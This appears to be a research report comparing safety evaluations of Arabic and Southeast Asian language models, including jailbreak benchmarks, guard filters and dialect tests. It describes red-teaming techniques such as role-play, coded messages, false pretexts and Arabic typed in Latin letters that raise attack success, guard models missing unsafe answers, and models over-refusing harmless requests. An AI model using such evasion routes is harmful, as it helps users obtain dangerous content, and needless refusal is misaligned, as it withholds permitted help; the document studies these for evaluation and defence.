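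Like ALLaM, Fanar-27B started from a pre-trained base model rather than a chat model. Its base was Gemma 3 27B, so Google's own chat version of Gemma 3 27B is a useful comparison.

### Fanar-27B's safety scores

QCRI tested Fanar-27B with aiXamine, a platform it developed. The platform sends prompts to a model and scores the answers with fixed rules or several judge models (*aiXamine*, 2026). The results cover 46 benchmarks in nine areas, including code security, hallucination, privacy and harmful requests. The overall score is the plain average of the nine area scores. Higher scores are better in every area, including over-refusal.

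| Model | Overall | Jailbreaking | Over-refusal | Safety and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B preview v2 | 70.96 | 81.57 | 84.05 | 98.14 |
| Fanar-27B | 72.62 | 59.72 | 94.66 | 86.51 |
| Jais 2 70B | 70.03 | 58.88 | 87.58 | 93.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B chat | 70.53 | 47.99 | 94.64 | 92.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.97 | 47.81 | 93.97 | 94.05 |

Fanar-27B came second overall among nine models, two points ahead of Gemma's chat model. Abbas and colleagues attribute that lead to their own training. Fanar's safety and alignment score, 86.51, was the lowest of the nine and more than six points below Gemma's, but they cite it as a sign of "strong safeguards against generating harmful outputs". They also praise its score for handling unfamiliar inputs, which ranked sixth.

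Fanar-27B's lead over Gemma comes mainly from two other areas: jailbreaking, where it scored almost 12 points higher, and fairness and bias, where it scored almost 10 points higher. The jailbreak gain fits with the new training data and didn't come with worse over-refusal, where Fanar-27B had the best score of the nine models. QCRI's training seems to have made the model harder to trick but somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests than Google's version. The comparison isn't perfect, because QCRI also continued Gemma's pre-training on its own data.

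ALLaM had by far the best scores for jailbreaking and for safety and alignment, so some of the best published evidence of the Saudi model's safety comes from a Qatari competitor. It also had the second-lowest score on over-refusal, which suggests that some of its safety came from refusing harmless requests.

The safety results don't specify the language of the prompts, although the report labels many of its other tests as English or Arabic. This omission is a serious gap for an Arabic model. The sections on training and evaluation also don't describe any human red-teaming.

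### How FanarGuard works

On the Fanar platform, QCRI supplements the model with an outside safety filter, FanarGuard. The Fanar 2.0 team wrote that training "cannot guarantee safety" and called such filters "indispensable as a complementary safeguard".

Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025), in *FanarGuard*, trained a guard model that takes a prompt and its answer as one piece of text and gives two scores from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for cultural fit. Most guard models instead sort text into safe and unsafe. Their example is the question of whether it is OK to eat frog meat. An answer that calls it safe and a delicacy is harmless in the usual sense but conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies, so it should score high on harmlessness and low on cultural fit.

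The team took the harmlessness examples from public English datasets and translated them into Arabic with Google Translate, because language models often refused to translate dangerous material. For the cultural examples, the team started with replies that Fanar users had flagged as conflicting with Arab norms, and listed sensitive subjects such as family life, gender roles, religion and politics. Language models wrote prompts on each subject. The prompts that drew the worst answers became examples for a second round, which brought the total to 22,264.

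The team gave the answering models one of two system prompts to get both good and bad answers. One asked for replies in line with Arab and Middle Eastern norms, and the other asked for replies closer to Western ones. Translating the set into Arabic then doubled its size.

Judge models from Alibaba, Google and Cohere scored the answers using QCRI's written criteria. The harmlessness label was the average of their scores, while the cultural fit label was the lowest score. If three judges gave an answer 5 and a fourth gave it 2, the label would be 4.25 for harmlessness but 2 for cultural fit. Training FanarGuard on the lowest cultural score rather than the average probably makes it flag more answers on cultural grounds.

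Most of the answers had high scores, so the team discarded many of the high-scoring ones to balance the data. That left about 468,000 examples for harmlessness and 434,000 for culture. QCRI usually quotes the first figure, but it includes 94,000 examples that the team set aside for validation and testing. The team trained FanarGuard to reduce the squared difference between its two scores and the judges' labels. The platform uses the version with 4 billion parameters, and Fatehkia and colleagues also built versions with 2 billion and 0.4 billion.

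A service operator chooses the cut-off for each score. One operator could block anything below 3 for harmlessness and ignore the cultural score, while a religious charity might require high scores on both. Two scores are more flexible than a single label, and they separate harmlessness from cultural fit, which the Jais 2 safety tests often mix.

The cultural score could still cause trouble if an operator uses it to block answers. *Fanar 2.0* gives a traditional recipe for Caribbean cake, which contains rum, as an example of a safe but culturally unsuitable reply. Many users would welcome the warning, but an Arab Christian who wants to bake the cake might not. Fatehkia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to capture differences between Arabic-speaking communities. They argue that people often experience a breach of cultural norms as harmful or alienating, and that it can damage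 the institution running the chatbot. That's a good reason to give an operator the score, but a weaker reason to hide the recipe from everyone.

FanarGuard judges one exchange at a time, so it could miss a harmful request spread over several messages. Its builders say most existing filters work the same way.

The Fanar-27B download doesn't include the FanarGuard filter. QCRI offers the filter through an online API and has published the cultural test set for download. It is unclear from the API whether the filter's weights are also public. If they aren't, anyone running Fanar-27B privately would have to send each conversation to QCRI to get the same protection, which would defeat much of the purpose of running it privately.

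### The Arabic Falcon models

This section has much less evidence on Falcon. None of the documents discussed here is a report or model card for Falcon-H1-Arabic, so they don't establish what Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) disclosed about the model's safety data, tests or red-teaming.

The *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024), an older TII document, covers a general model whose licence includes an acceptable use policy that TII says "promotes the responsible use of AI". This kind of safeguard can give a builder grounds to object to misuse, but it doesn't affect what the model writes. It also isn't evidence about the later Arabic models.

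*State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) introduces Arabic-DeepSeek-R1, a rival model that beat the 34B Falcon-H1-Arabic on all seven benchmarks in a comparison that included safety. The results don't show how TII trained Falcon to handle harmful requests.

### Culture or harm?

Abdelnasser and colleagues, who built SalamahBench, argue that public descriptions of Fanar and ALLaM emphasize "cultural and linguistic alignment rather than explicit harm-aware optimization". They cite the first Fanar report and the 2024 ALLaM paper for this, but they tested Fanar 2 and ALLaM 2.

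The claim is too strong about ALLaM's training but about right on its testing. SDAIA's team used preference training partly because the model's guardrails were weak, and the training prompts covered illegal activities and known kinds of attack. However, the team's safety benchmarks were about ethics, culture and truthfulness. The claim is more accurate for the first Fanar models. Safety was one of 11 skills, while cultural values shaped the filtering, the synthetic data and the order of training.

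It is out of date for Fanar 2.0, which has jailbreak training, a filter with a separate harmlessness score and a broad set of safety tests. Even so, QCRI paid closer attention to culture. It ran its cultural test after every training stage, but it mentions safety only among the tests of the finished model. The uncensored models wrote bad answers for cultural training, and users' complaints shaped FanarGuard's cultural data. FanarGuard's harmlessness data came from public English datasets and Arabic translations of them.

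Abdelnasser and colleagues also make the narrower criticism that this kind of training doesn't target safety risks specific to Arabic. That still seems fair, because QCRI detailed what might offend an Arab user but published no similar list of the ways people ask for dangerous help in Arabic or its dialects.

### What each builder disclosed

In the table, "none described" refers only to the technical reports, and the model cards may contain more. "Not checked" means the builder may or may not have disclosed the information.

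| Model | Safety training | Safety tests | Human attacks before release | Separate filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, 2024 models | Preference training on 25,854 human-checked examples, with the share about harm not given | Ethics, culture and truthfulness, in Arabic and English | Attack prompts, but no success rate | None described |
| Fanar Star and Prime, 2025 | Two rounds of SFT, then about 250,000 preference pairs, with no separate count for safety | Not checked | Feedback from external testers | Yes, in the hosted service |
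| Fanar-27B, 2026 | Jailbreak and override examples, then 280,000 preference pairs on all subjects | aiXamine, 46 benchmarks, language not given | None described | FanarGuard, in the hosted service and through an API |
| ALLaM 2 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Falcon-H1-Arabic, 2026 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

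## What did later tests of the Arabic models find?

Outside tests have mostly gone well for Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and badly for Jais 2. The largest, SalamahBench, has 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and five dialects. In the September 2026 version, Abdelnasser and colleagues report a strict attack success rate of 4.4% for ALLaM 2, 9.2% for Fanar 2 and 19.8% for Karnak 1, an Egyptian model. They tested Jais 2 only on the MSA prompts, where its rate was more than four times that of the two models tested alongside it.

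### How the paired prompts work

The team pooled prompts from nine existing datasets, including AraSafe and the Arabic LLM Safeguard benchmark, and added 100 defamation prompts drafted by GPT-5.6. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash converted any prompts that weren't already in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 then flagged the harmful prompts, and human reviewers resolved disagreements, removed false positives and checked the categories. One person reviewed most prompts, but on a sample of 500, two reviewers agreed about harmfulness 94.4% of the time.

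Gemini then rewrote each Modern Standard Arabic prompt in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. It refused 157 times, and the team retried those prompts or gave them to another model until only two refusals remained. Dropping the refused prompts would have made the test milder, probably in the most dangerous categories.

All six versions of a prompt share one source, so testers can count how many answers change when only the wording does. On the 166 prompts about intellectual property, switching from Modern Standard Arabic to Saudi Arabic changed 34 of Fanar 2's answers from safe to unsafe and 14 from unsafe to safe. That is a net increase of 20 unsafe answers, or 12 percentage points.

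The translation is the weak point. Native speakers rated 120 of the Egyptian prompts 4.85 out of 5 on average, with the lowest score (4.59) for how authentically Egyptian they were. The same check on the other four dialects is still under way. Gemini also produced all the dialect wording, because the team first converted AraSafe's prompts into MSA, including those that people had typed in dialect. Real users may write quite differently from Gemini.

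### What changed in dialect

Abdelnasser and colleagues measure the effect of dialect with what they call Dialect Shift:

Dialect Shift = macro-averaged ASR in the dialect − macro-averaged ASR in MSA

A positive number means the model was less safe in dialect. For Fanar 2 in Lebanese Arabic, the difference is 13.6 − 11.4, or +2.2 points. The macro average covers 11 named categories of harm. It leaves out a mixed group of 3,503 prompts (42% of the test), which the plain ASR includes.

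| | ALLaM 2 (7B) | Fanar 2 (27B) | Karnak 1 (41B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ASR, all six varieties | 4.4% | 9.2% | 19.8% |
| Share of prompts refused, all six varieties | 80.0% | 68.8% | 58.1% |
| Macro-averaged ASR, MSA | 7.4% | 11.4% | 21.5% |
| Saudi | 6.2% | 12.9% | 24.1% |
| Moroccan | 8.3% | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Syrian | 6.6% | 12.7% | 25.7% |
| Lebanese | 6.4% | 13.6% | 26.6% |
| Egyptian | 5.8% | 12.9% | 24.8% |
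| Mean Dialect Shift, in points | −0.8 | +1.5 | +3.9 |
| 95% interval | −1.7 to +0.1 | +0.4 to +2.6 | +2.7 to +5.1 |

ALLaM's mean shift was not distinguishable from zero. Karnak became less safe in all five dialects. Fanar's rate also rose in all five, but only the Saudi and Lebanese increases remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

These shifts are smaller than one might expect if refusals learned in MSA failed in everyday Arabic. The choice of model matters much more than the dialect. Fanar's score in its worst dialect is about two points above its MSA score, while Karnak's MSA score is ten points above Fanar's. Dialect may matter little because the models fall back on MSA to handle it. In a sample of 1,440 answers, 98.5% were in MSA, whatever form of Arabic the user wrote in.

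Some categories changed more than the averages. ALLaM's ASR for chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons fell from 19.5% in MSA to an average of 11.4% in dialect, and without that category its mean shift is about zero. Its ASR for intellectual property rose in every dialect. Karnak's pattern is more worrying, because its ASR for these weapons rose from 42.9% in MSA to between 50.2% and 59.3% in dialect. That is a very poor result, even though it doesn't measure the share of answers that would actually help someone build a weapon. The strict count includes controversial answers, and the grader doesn't check whether technical details are correct.

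All these figures come from Qwen3Guard, the guard model that agreed most closely with human labels. Meta's Llama Guard 4 ranked the three models in the same order, at 1.5%, 2.7% and 8.8%. PolyGuard reversed the order, but it missed most of the answers that people had labelled unsafe.

The team also ran Qwen 3.8 27B, a general multilingual model from Alibaba, on the full test. Its strict ASR was 1.4% in MSA and between 2.5% and 3.6% in the dialects. The average over all six varieties was about 2.6%, lower than for any of the three Arabic models. Llama Guard 4 also gave Qwen low rates, from 0.3% to 3.0%, which suggests that the result isn't just due to bias in Qwen3Guard, which comes from the same developer as Qwen.

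This counts against the idea that an Arabic specialist will be safer for Arabic speakers. In the specialists' favour, ALLaM's macro-averaged ASR hardly changed between MSA and dialect, while Qwen's rose from 1.3% to as much as 5.9%, mostly because of intellectual property. ALLaM may have learned something about dialect that Qwen hasn't, though its ASR was already higher in MSA.

### Jais 2, Fanar 1 and Falcon H1R

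Three other models were tested only in Modern Standard Arabic. Falcon H1R is a general reasoning model with some Arabic, so its result is weak evidence about Falcon-H1-Arabic.

| MSA prompts only | Jais 2 8B | Fanar 1 9B | Falcon H1R 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, Qwen3Guard, strict | 24.3% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| ASR, Qwen3Guard, loose | 13.5% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| ASR, Llama Guard 4 | 22.7% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
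| ASR, PolyGuard | 8.8% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| ASR, majority of the three graders | 12.0% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Share of prompts refused | 64.5% | 81.7% | 94.6% |

Jais 2 was the most vulnerable of the three models under every grader. Its strict attack success rate was 69.3% for intellectual property and about 30% or higher for defamation, weapons and non-violent crimes. It did fairly well only on privacy, at 5.7%.

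This is more consistent with the builders' own score for general harms, where about 19% of the 8B model's answers were unsafe, than with their headline average.

Falcon's refusal rate of 94.6% is harder to interpret because SalamahBench has no harmless prompts to test for over-refusal. Falcon was weakest on sexual content (10.0%) and hate (7.9%), where Fanar 1 did better.

The totals in this table cover only MSA, so they can't be compared with the 4.4%, 9.2% and 19.8% from all six varieties. The macro-averaged MSA scores are comparable across the six models because all of them answered the same 8,270 MSA prompts under the same settings. The last column leaves out intellectual property, which has only 2% of the prompts but makes up one-eleventh of the macro-average.

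| Model, MSA only | Macro-averaged ASR | Intellectual property | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon H1R 7B | 4.5% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| ALLaM 2 7B | 7.4% | 22.9% | 5.9% |
| Fanar 1 9B | 10.3% | 54.8% | 5.9% |
| Fanar 2 27B | 11.4% | 30.1% | 9.5% |
| Karnak 1 41B | 21.5% | 62.7% | 17.4% |
| Jais 2 8B | 26.1% | 69.3% | 21.8% |

Many operators would worry less about a chatbot that reproduces a copyrighted text than about one that helps with fraud or violence, so the last column is probably more useful to them. Fanar 2 looks clearly worse there than the smaller model it replaced. Its ASR was 8.4% for violent crimes and 14.0% for non-violent crimes, compared with 3.0% and 8.2% for Fanar 1. The full averages are close only because Fanar 2 improved a lot on intellectual property. Fanar-27B also scored poorly on safety and alignment in QCRI's own tests.

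Fanar's hosted service adds the FanarGuard filter, which might catch some of these answers. Abdelnasser and colleagues tested the filter on 120 answers that people had already labelled. With a cut-off of 3 out of 5, it flagged only 7 of the 24 unsafe ones. The sample is small, and a stricter cut-off would presumably catch more, but on this evidence an operator shouldn't rely on the filter to catch the model's unsafe answers.

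### Did Jais 2 have its safety prompt?

Abdelnasser and colleagues don't mention a system prompt for any model they tested. They describe the prompting conditions as identical, which suggests that Jais 2 ran without the safety prompt its builders had written. The download may also apply default instructions of its own, and the paper doesn't settle this.

The safety prompt would probably have helped, but not enough to change the ranking. Its biggest effect was on regional politics, which the SalamahBench team treats as sensitive but not inherently harmful. A 30% cut, like the 70B model's on general harms, would lower the 8B model's strict ASR from 24.3% to about 17%, still roughly three times Fanar 1's rate. This estimate is rough because the models and prompts differ. Testing the weights alone is still fair, because people who download Jais 2 have to add the safety prompt themselves.

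### Harmless requests and Arabic in Latin letters

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested for over-refusal at the American University of Beirut. They gave five models 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts from AraSafe and counted the refusals in each group. These are four of the five:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
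|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2% | 19.4% |
| Fanar 1 9B | 74.7% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 8.3% |

Of the five models, ALLaM refused harmful prompts most often, but it also refused about one in five harmless prompts. Some of its good scores on other tests may therefore come from excess caution, as QCRI's over-refusal test also suggested. Fanar 1 refused fewer harmful prompts and more harmless ones than Llama 3. The refusal rates for harmless prompts may be somewhat inflated, because the guard model that counted refusals was right about 88.7% of the time when humans checked it.

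Human reviewers examined 44 answers that did not properly refuse a harmful prompt and judged 25 of them harmful. The rest were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections.

Zbib and colleagues also tested Arabizi (Arabic typed in Latin letters), which SalamahBench leaves out. On a separate set of 730 synthetic prompts, Egyptian and Levantine wording generally had a modest effect on the results, while Arabizi changed them much more. Fanar lost most of its caution, refusing only 43.8% of the harmful Arabizi prompts and 3.3% of the harmless ones. ALLaM refused 70.0% of the harmful prompts but also 45.0% of the harmless ones, which would frustrate anyone who types this way.

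The Arabizi evidence is weaker than the rest because the grader's accuracy fell to 77.5% on Arabizi and reviewers found about a quarter of the sampled prompts unnatural or wrong. Still, the size of the change suggests that developers who test dialects only in Arabic script could be missing a bigger problem.

The Beirut team then fixed some of this by fine-tuning Fanar on a mix of helpful answers and refusals in MSA. On AraSafe, the tuned model refused 90.0% of harmful prompts and only 14.0% of harmless ones, both better than before. In Arabizi, it still refused only 53.3% of harmful prompts. QCRI could presumably have made the same improvement in MSA, but Arabizi seems to need its own training data.

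### ASAS and the models of early 2025

ASAS, short for Arabic Safety Index, is more useful as a historical record than as a guide to current models, because the models it covers date from early 2025 or before. They include Jais 30B, which its builders have since replaced twice. Abed and colleagues submitted an anonymous version of the paper to a 2025 conference, and the version with their names is from August 2026.

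Its method is still valuable because people wrote all 801 prompts and graded the answers. The red-teamers tried to get the most unsafe answer they could on each subject and recorded the prompt that worked best. They wrote in Modern Standard Arabic and used eight kinds of attack, including role-play, coded messages, false academic pretexts and conversations that gradually turn harmful. The graders sorted answers into four levels, from safe to extremely unsafe.

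| Model | Safe overall | Guns and illegal weapons | Islamic and Arab culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 46% | 66% |
| ALLaM 7B preview | 58% | 24% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 9% | 57% |
| Fanar | 50% | 24% | 31% |
| Jais 30B | 49% | 15% | 43% |
| Mistral Saba | 45% | 2% | 52% |
| Command R7B Arabic | 43% | 2% | 44% |

These scores are far lower than SalamahBench's, mainly because the prompts are harder. The red-teamers kept the prompts that had worked, so a score of 50% means that a skilled attacker writing in Arabic could fairly often get a harmful response, not that half of all harmful requests would succeed. Abed and colleagues don't specify which models the red-teamers attacked while writing the prompts, and those models could score worse than the others for that reason alone.

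Jais 30B's most alarming result was on direct requests for harmful content, which it answered safely only 26% of the time. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only about 88 such prompts, but a model in public use should do much better. Jais scored 27% on coded messages. ALLaM was weakest on storytelling, where 70% of its answers were unsafe.

Fanar had the lowest score of the seven models on Islamic and Arab culture, even though its builders put so much effort into cultural values. This category made up a quarter of the test and included religious accuracy, political bias and human rights in Arab countries. Fanar also had the highest rate of unjustified refusals, at 18.5% of all its refusals.

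Across the models as a whole, attacks spread over several turns were the least effective and direct requests were among the most effective, the reverse of what one might expect. The team's scoring method may partly explain this. A multi-turn attack opens with harmless prompts, and if the graders also scored the answers to those, the attack would look weaker than it was.

### How independent were the testers?

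Three of ALLaM's core contributors helped run ASAS, and M Saiful Bari, a named author of the ASAS paper, is also first author of the 2024 ALLaM paper. ASAS is therefore not an independent test of ALLaM. Abed and colleagues don't mention the connection, and the anonymous version of their paper couldn't reveal it. They also don't report whether the graders knew which model had written each answer. Their finding that ALLaM was the safest regional model needs support from other tests.

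Other tests support ALLaM's good result in ASAS. ALLaM 2 had the lowest attack success rate of the three models in SalamahBench's dialect test, and ALLaM 7B refused the most harmful prompts in the Beirut study. ALLaM also ranked first for jailbreak resistance and safety in tests by QCRI, which builds a rival model. Former colleagues of the ALLaM team may have given the model some advantage in ASAS, perhaps just by writing attacks like the ones they had trained it to resist. But they also published its 70% failure rate on storytelling, and ALLaM and GPT-4o were only four points apart.

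SalamahBench looks more independent. Its researchers work at Compumacy, a company in Cairo, and at universities in Saudi Arabia, the United States and the United Kingdom. None lists an affiliation with the builder of a model they tested. Egypt's Karnak came last in the dialect test, so national loyalty probably didn't influence the results. Other researchers have to ask the team for the prompts, which makes the results harder to check. The Beirut researchers don't list any ties to ALLaM or Fanar either.

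### Newer versions

In November 2026, the Jais developers published the latest safety scores in *Jais 3* (2026), which covers the new Jais models and several older Arabic ones. They tested the models on the 1,254 harmful AraSafe prompts, 300 English prompts from HarmBench, a set of regional political questions, and XSTest, an English test that mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that look similar. Higher scores are better in every column.

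| Model | AraSafe, Arabic | HarmBench, English | Regional, government view | XSTest, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | 89.0% | 81.3% | 85.9% | 91.1% |
| Jais 2 70B | 88.1% | 71.0% | 83.4% | 92.0% |
| Jais 3 7B | 92.4% | 96.0% | 98.7% | 92.9% |
| Jais 3 32B | 93.1% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 92.7% |
| Jais 3 375B | 93.5% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 93.6% |
| ALLaM 7B preview | 94.1% | 92.0% | 61.1% | 89.1% |
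| Fanar 1 9B | 95.8% | 89.5% | 94.5% | 90.7% |
| Fanar 2 27B | 94.5% | 59.3% | 75.1% | 89.6% |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 88.2% | 55.5% | 93.3% | 89.1% |

The team reports that Jais 2 refused far fewer harmful requests, which fits the SalamahBench result. Jais 3 clearly improved, but more in English than in Arabic. It gained only three to five points on AraSafe, and the 7B model still refused less often than ALLaM or either Fanar model. Fanar 2 scored below Fanar 1 in all four columns of the comparison, including by 30 points on HarmBench, which adds to the evidence that Fanar became less safe between generations.

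It isn't clear how much of Jais 3's safety performance comes from the Jais team's own training, because the safety table has no scores for the finished K2 Horizon models that Jais 3 started from. The team now measures over-refusal in English, which is progress, but it left out AraSafe's harmless prompts, and Jais still has no published over-refusal rate in Arabic.

The preview version of ALLaM 7B, a rival model, was over 90% safe from the government's point of view in the *Jais 2* report but scores 61.1% here. Jais 2 8B lost only about four points. The team may have used a different preview release, different questions or a different grader, or had trouble running the model.

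The Jais team's AraSafe results also differ sharply from those of Zbib and colleagues, who used the same 1,254 harmful prompts. Zbib and colleagues found that Fanar 1 refused 74.7% of them and ALLaM 86.2%, while the Jais team reports 95.8% for Fanar 1 and 94.1% for ALLaM. The most likely reason is that Zbib and colleagues counted only actual refusals, while the Jais team may have counted any answer that didn't comply. The two tests also rank the models differently, with ALLaM ahead in the first and Fanar 1 in the second. Small differences between the Arabic models on AraSafe therefore mean very little.

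The safety section of *Jais 3* doesn't include SalamahBench or ASAS, the two tests on which earlier Jais models did badly. Running SalamahBench on Jais 3, in dialect as well as MSA, would be the most direct way to find out whether the builders have fixed the problem.

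## What did Southeast Asian builders publish about safety?

AI Singapore, the publicly funded builder of SEA-LION, warns that it hasn't tuned its chat models for safety, but it has published little about how they respond to harmful requests. The cards for the v1, v3 and v4.5 chat models give no attack success rate or refusal rate, and the "safety" score that AI Singapore reported for v4.8 in September 2026 measures neither. Its most substantial safety work is SEA-Guard, a set of guard models that developers have to add themselves.

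### A warning that dates from 2023

In the May 2026 card for Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT, AI Singapore follows its warning by telling developers and users that they "should perform their own safety fine-tuning and related security measures". It rejects liability for any damage and says it did not test the model "for robustness against adversarial prompting". This is unusually frank, but it leaves each developer to test how the model behaves.

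The first SEA-LION card, AI Singapore's *SEA-LION*, had no such warning. It covers the training data, hardware and team but doesn't mention safety. AI Singapore's *Commit History* (2023), the public log of edits to the 7B model, dates the early drafts to 31 October 2023. AI Singapore added a disclaimer a few edits later, shortly before a code update. AI Singapore (2023) made the same code update to the smaller 3B model on 14 November, so the disclaimer probably dates from the first half of that month.

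That first disclaimer was for a base model, and AI Singapore italicized the "not" in "not been aligned for safety". The warning was unremarkable because builders seldom train a base model to refuse. It matters more on a chat model, which people expect to behave like a finished assistant. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v1-7B-IT*, the card for the first commercially usable chat model, extends the warning to all "current SEA-LION models". The April 2025 version of *Gemma-SEA-LION-v3-9B-IT* repeats the sentence word for word. Neither card includes the line about adversarial prompting, so it is a later addition.

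In April 2024, Leslie Teo, AI Singapore's senior director of AI products, said the next two models would have more safety tuning to make them suitable for public use, Mah (2024) reported in *Singapore Wants To Train Its Sea-Lion AI Model Ethically*. A year later, the v3 card still had the old warning. AI Singapore may have added some safety examples and decided they weren't enough to justify removing the warning, but the card doesn't mention any.

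*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the models to other researchers, lists "alignment" in its published abstract among the stages of training after pre-training. That doesn't necessarily contradict the model cards, because developers often use the word for any preference training, including training that only makes answers clearer or more helpful.

Mark Pereira, who leads partnerships for AI Singapore's products, told Thian in early 2026 that SEA-LION's fluency in the region's languages makes models more resilient to jailbreaks in those languages (*What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*). He reasoned that global models get most of their safety tuning in English and so often miss harm in languages such as Thai. The interview included no test results, and a few months later the v4.5 card stated that nobody had tested that model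 against such attacks.

Pereira could still be right. A model that understands Thai better should be better at noticing that a Thai request is dangerous. But it should also be better at answering the request, and that effect could easily be larger if its builder never trained it to refuse.

AI Singapore has also presented SEA-LION's willingness to answer as an advantage. At the 2024 briefing that Mah covered, Teo's team compared it with Llama 2 and SeaLLM, a rival Southeast Asian model. SEA-LION gave advice that fitted the local context, while the other two might decline questions that seemed sensitive, or give generic or bad advice. The comparison was fair, since over-refusal is a real problem for users, but handling sensitive questions well is little evidence of how a model handles dangerous ones.

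### Why the toxicity test doesn't measure refusals

AI Singapore lists toxicity detection among the tests for v4.5, as part of SEA-HELM, its own set of language tests for the region. According to the v1 card, the model in that version of the task had to label Indonesian posts from a hate-speech dataset, and AI Singapore scored the labels with F1. The task included no harmful requests, so it didn't test whether the model would refuse them.

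The v1 results show how far apart detection and refusal can be:

| Model | Indonesian toxicity detection (F1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 63.96 |
| SeaLLM 7B v2 | 55.24 |
| Sailor 7B Chat | 52.07 |
| SEA-LION v1 7B, research version | 24.45 |
| SEA-LION v1 7B, commercial version | 17.98 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.00 |

A model that refuses often can still fail this test completely. Llama 2's chat model scored zero, even though AI Singapore's own demonstration presented Llama 2 as a model that declined sensitive questions. The score may partly reflect a rule that only answers in the right language counted, since Llama 2 was trained on little Indonesian.

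For v4.5, AI Singapore names the toxicity task but omits it from its list of metrics, and refers readers to an online leaderboard for the results.

### The safety scores for v4.8

SEA-LION v4.8 has a dedicated safety score from SEA-SafeguardBench, a test of culturally specific safety in Southeast Asian languages that AI Singapore added to SEA-HELM. The test checks whether a model can identify culturally inappropriate prompts and responses. This is closer to what a chatbot needs than labelling hateful posts, because it involves assessing requests as well as other text. But it still measures recognition rather than refusal, so the v4.8 scores can't be compared with the refusal rates that outside testers published for the Arabic models.

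AI Singapore built v4.8 on NVIDIA's 30B and 120B Nemotron 3 models. It continued pre-training NVIDIA's pre-trained versions on question answering, reasoning, code and translation. It then used distillation, as it had for v4.5. This time the model in training wrote the answers itself, and a much larger Nemotron model was the teacher. Finally, AI Singapore merged the results with finished NVIDIA models.

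v4.8 could have acquired Nemotron's refusals through the larger model or through the merge. The larger model can teach refusals only if the training prompts include requests it would refuse. Those prompts came from AI Singapore's general instruction data, for which it doesn't describe a safety portion.

These are the safety scores from September 2026, with a plain average of the seven languages added at the bottom. AI Singapore adjusts its scores for lucky guesses, so a model that scored zero probably did no better than chance.

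| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 Super 120B | SEA-LION v4.8 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.20 |
| Filipino | 32.84 | 36.16 | 37.87 | 45.18 | 41.89 |
| Indonesian | 54.40 | 55.02 | 46.07 | 55.19 | 49.32 |
| Malay | 27.32 | 28.78 | 24.58 | 21.35 | 34.73 |
| Tamil | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 65.55 |
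| Thai | 56.66 | 14.05 | 45.81 | 30.40 | 32.28 |
| Vietnamese | 40.45 | 36.61 | 48.80 | 47.42 | 47.50 |
| Average | 30.24 | 24.37 | 29.02 | 28.51 | 40.21 |

The 30B model scored no higher overall than Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA's chat model built from the same pre-trained version. It scored higher in Filipino and Vietnamese but about eight points lower in Indonesian and almost 11 points lower in Thai. AI Singapore merged the 30B model with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which scored only 14.05 in Thai, and this may have contributed to the lower Thai score.

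The 120B model's average is almost 12 points above Nemotron's, and four-fifths of that gain comes from Tamil, where the score rose from zero to 65.55. Over the same training, the model's score for general language understanding in Tamil rose from about 18 to 80. The simplest explanation is that the model learned Tamil and could then recognize harmful Tamil text as well. This benefits Tamil speakers and supports part of Pereira's argument about fluency.

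In Indonesian, by contrast, the 120B model's understanding improved by more than 14 points, but its safety score fell by almost six. Better command of a language evidently doesn't guarantee better judgement about harm in it. Because Indonesia is the region's most populous country, this loss could affect more people than the Tamil gain.

AI Singapore acknowledges that safety is one of several areas where results improved in some languages and worsened in others. It ran each test eight times and calculated confidence intervals, but published the safety scores without them. Small differences, such as the 120B model's gain of 0.08 points in Vietnamese, are best ignored.

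### How the SEA-Guard data was made

The SEA-Guard models run separately from the chat model. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEA-Guard* that existing guards miss local harms because their training data is mostly English or machine-translated from English. In one of their examples, leading guards let through a prompt that assumes everyone in Indonesia is Muslim, and the chatbot answered as if that were true.

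The team had too few native speakers to write the training data by hand, so language models wrote nearly all of it. Each example started as a specification that gave one of 53 cultural topics, a country, a type of prompt and a target level of harm. A model turned the specification into written guidelines like those a human annotator would receive. Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B then wrote the prompt in a chosen language, from the perspective of a person of a given age, sex and country. The persona matters because neighbouring countries can celebrate the same festival differently. During Songkran, the new year festival, people in Myanmar bathe Buddha images at the start and people in Thailand do so at the end. Four models, including SEA-LION, then answered the prompts.

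To label the data, a model reasoned about each example ten separate times and each time chose one of five levels, from safe (0) to harmful (1) in steps of 0.25. The harmfulness score is the average:

h = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

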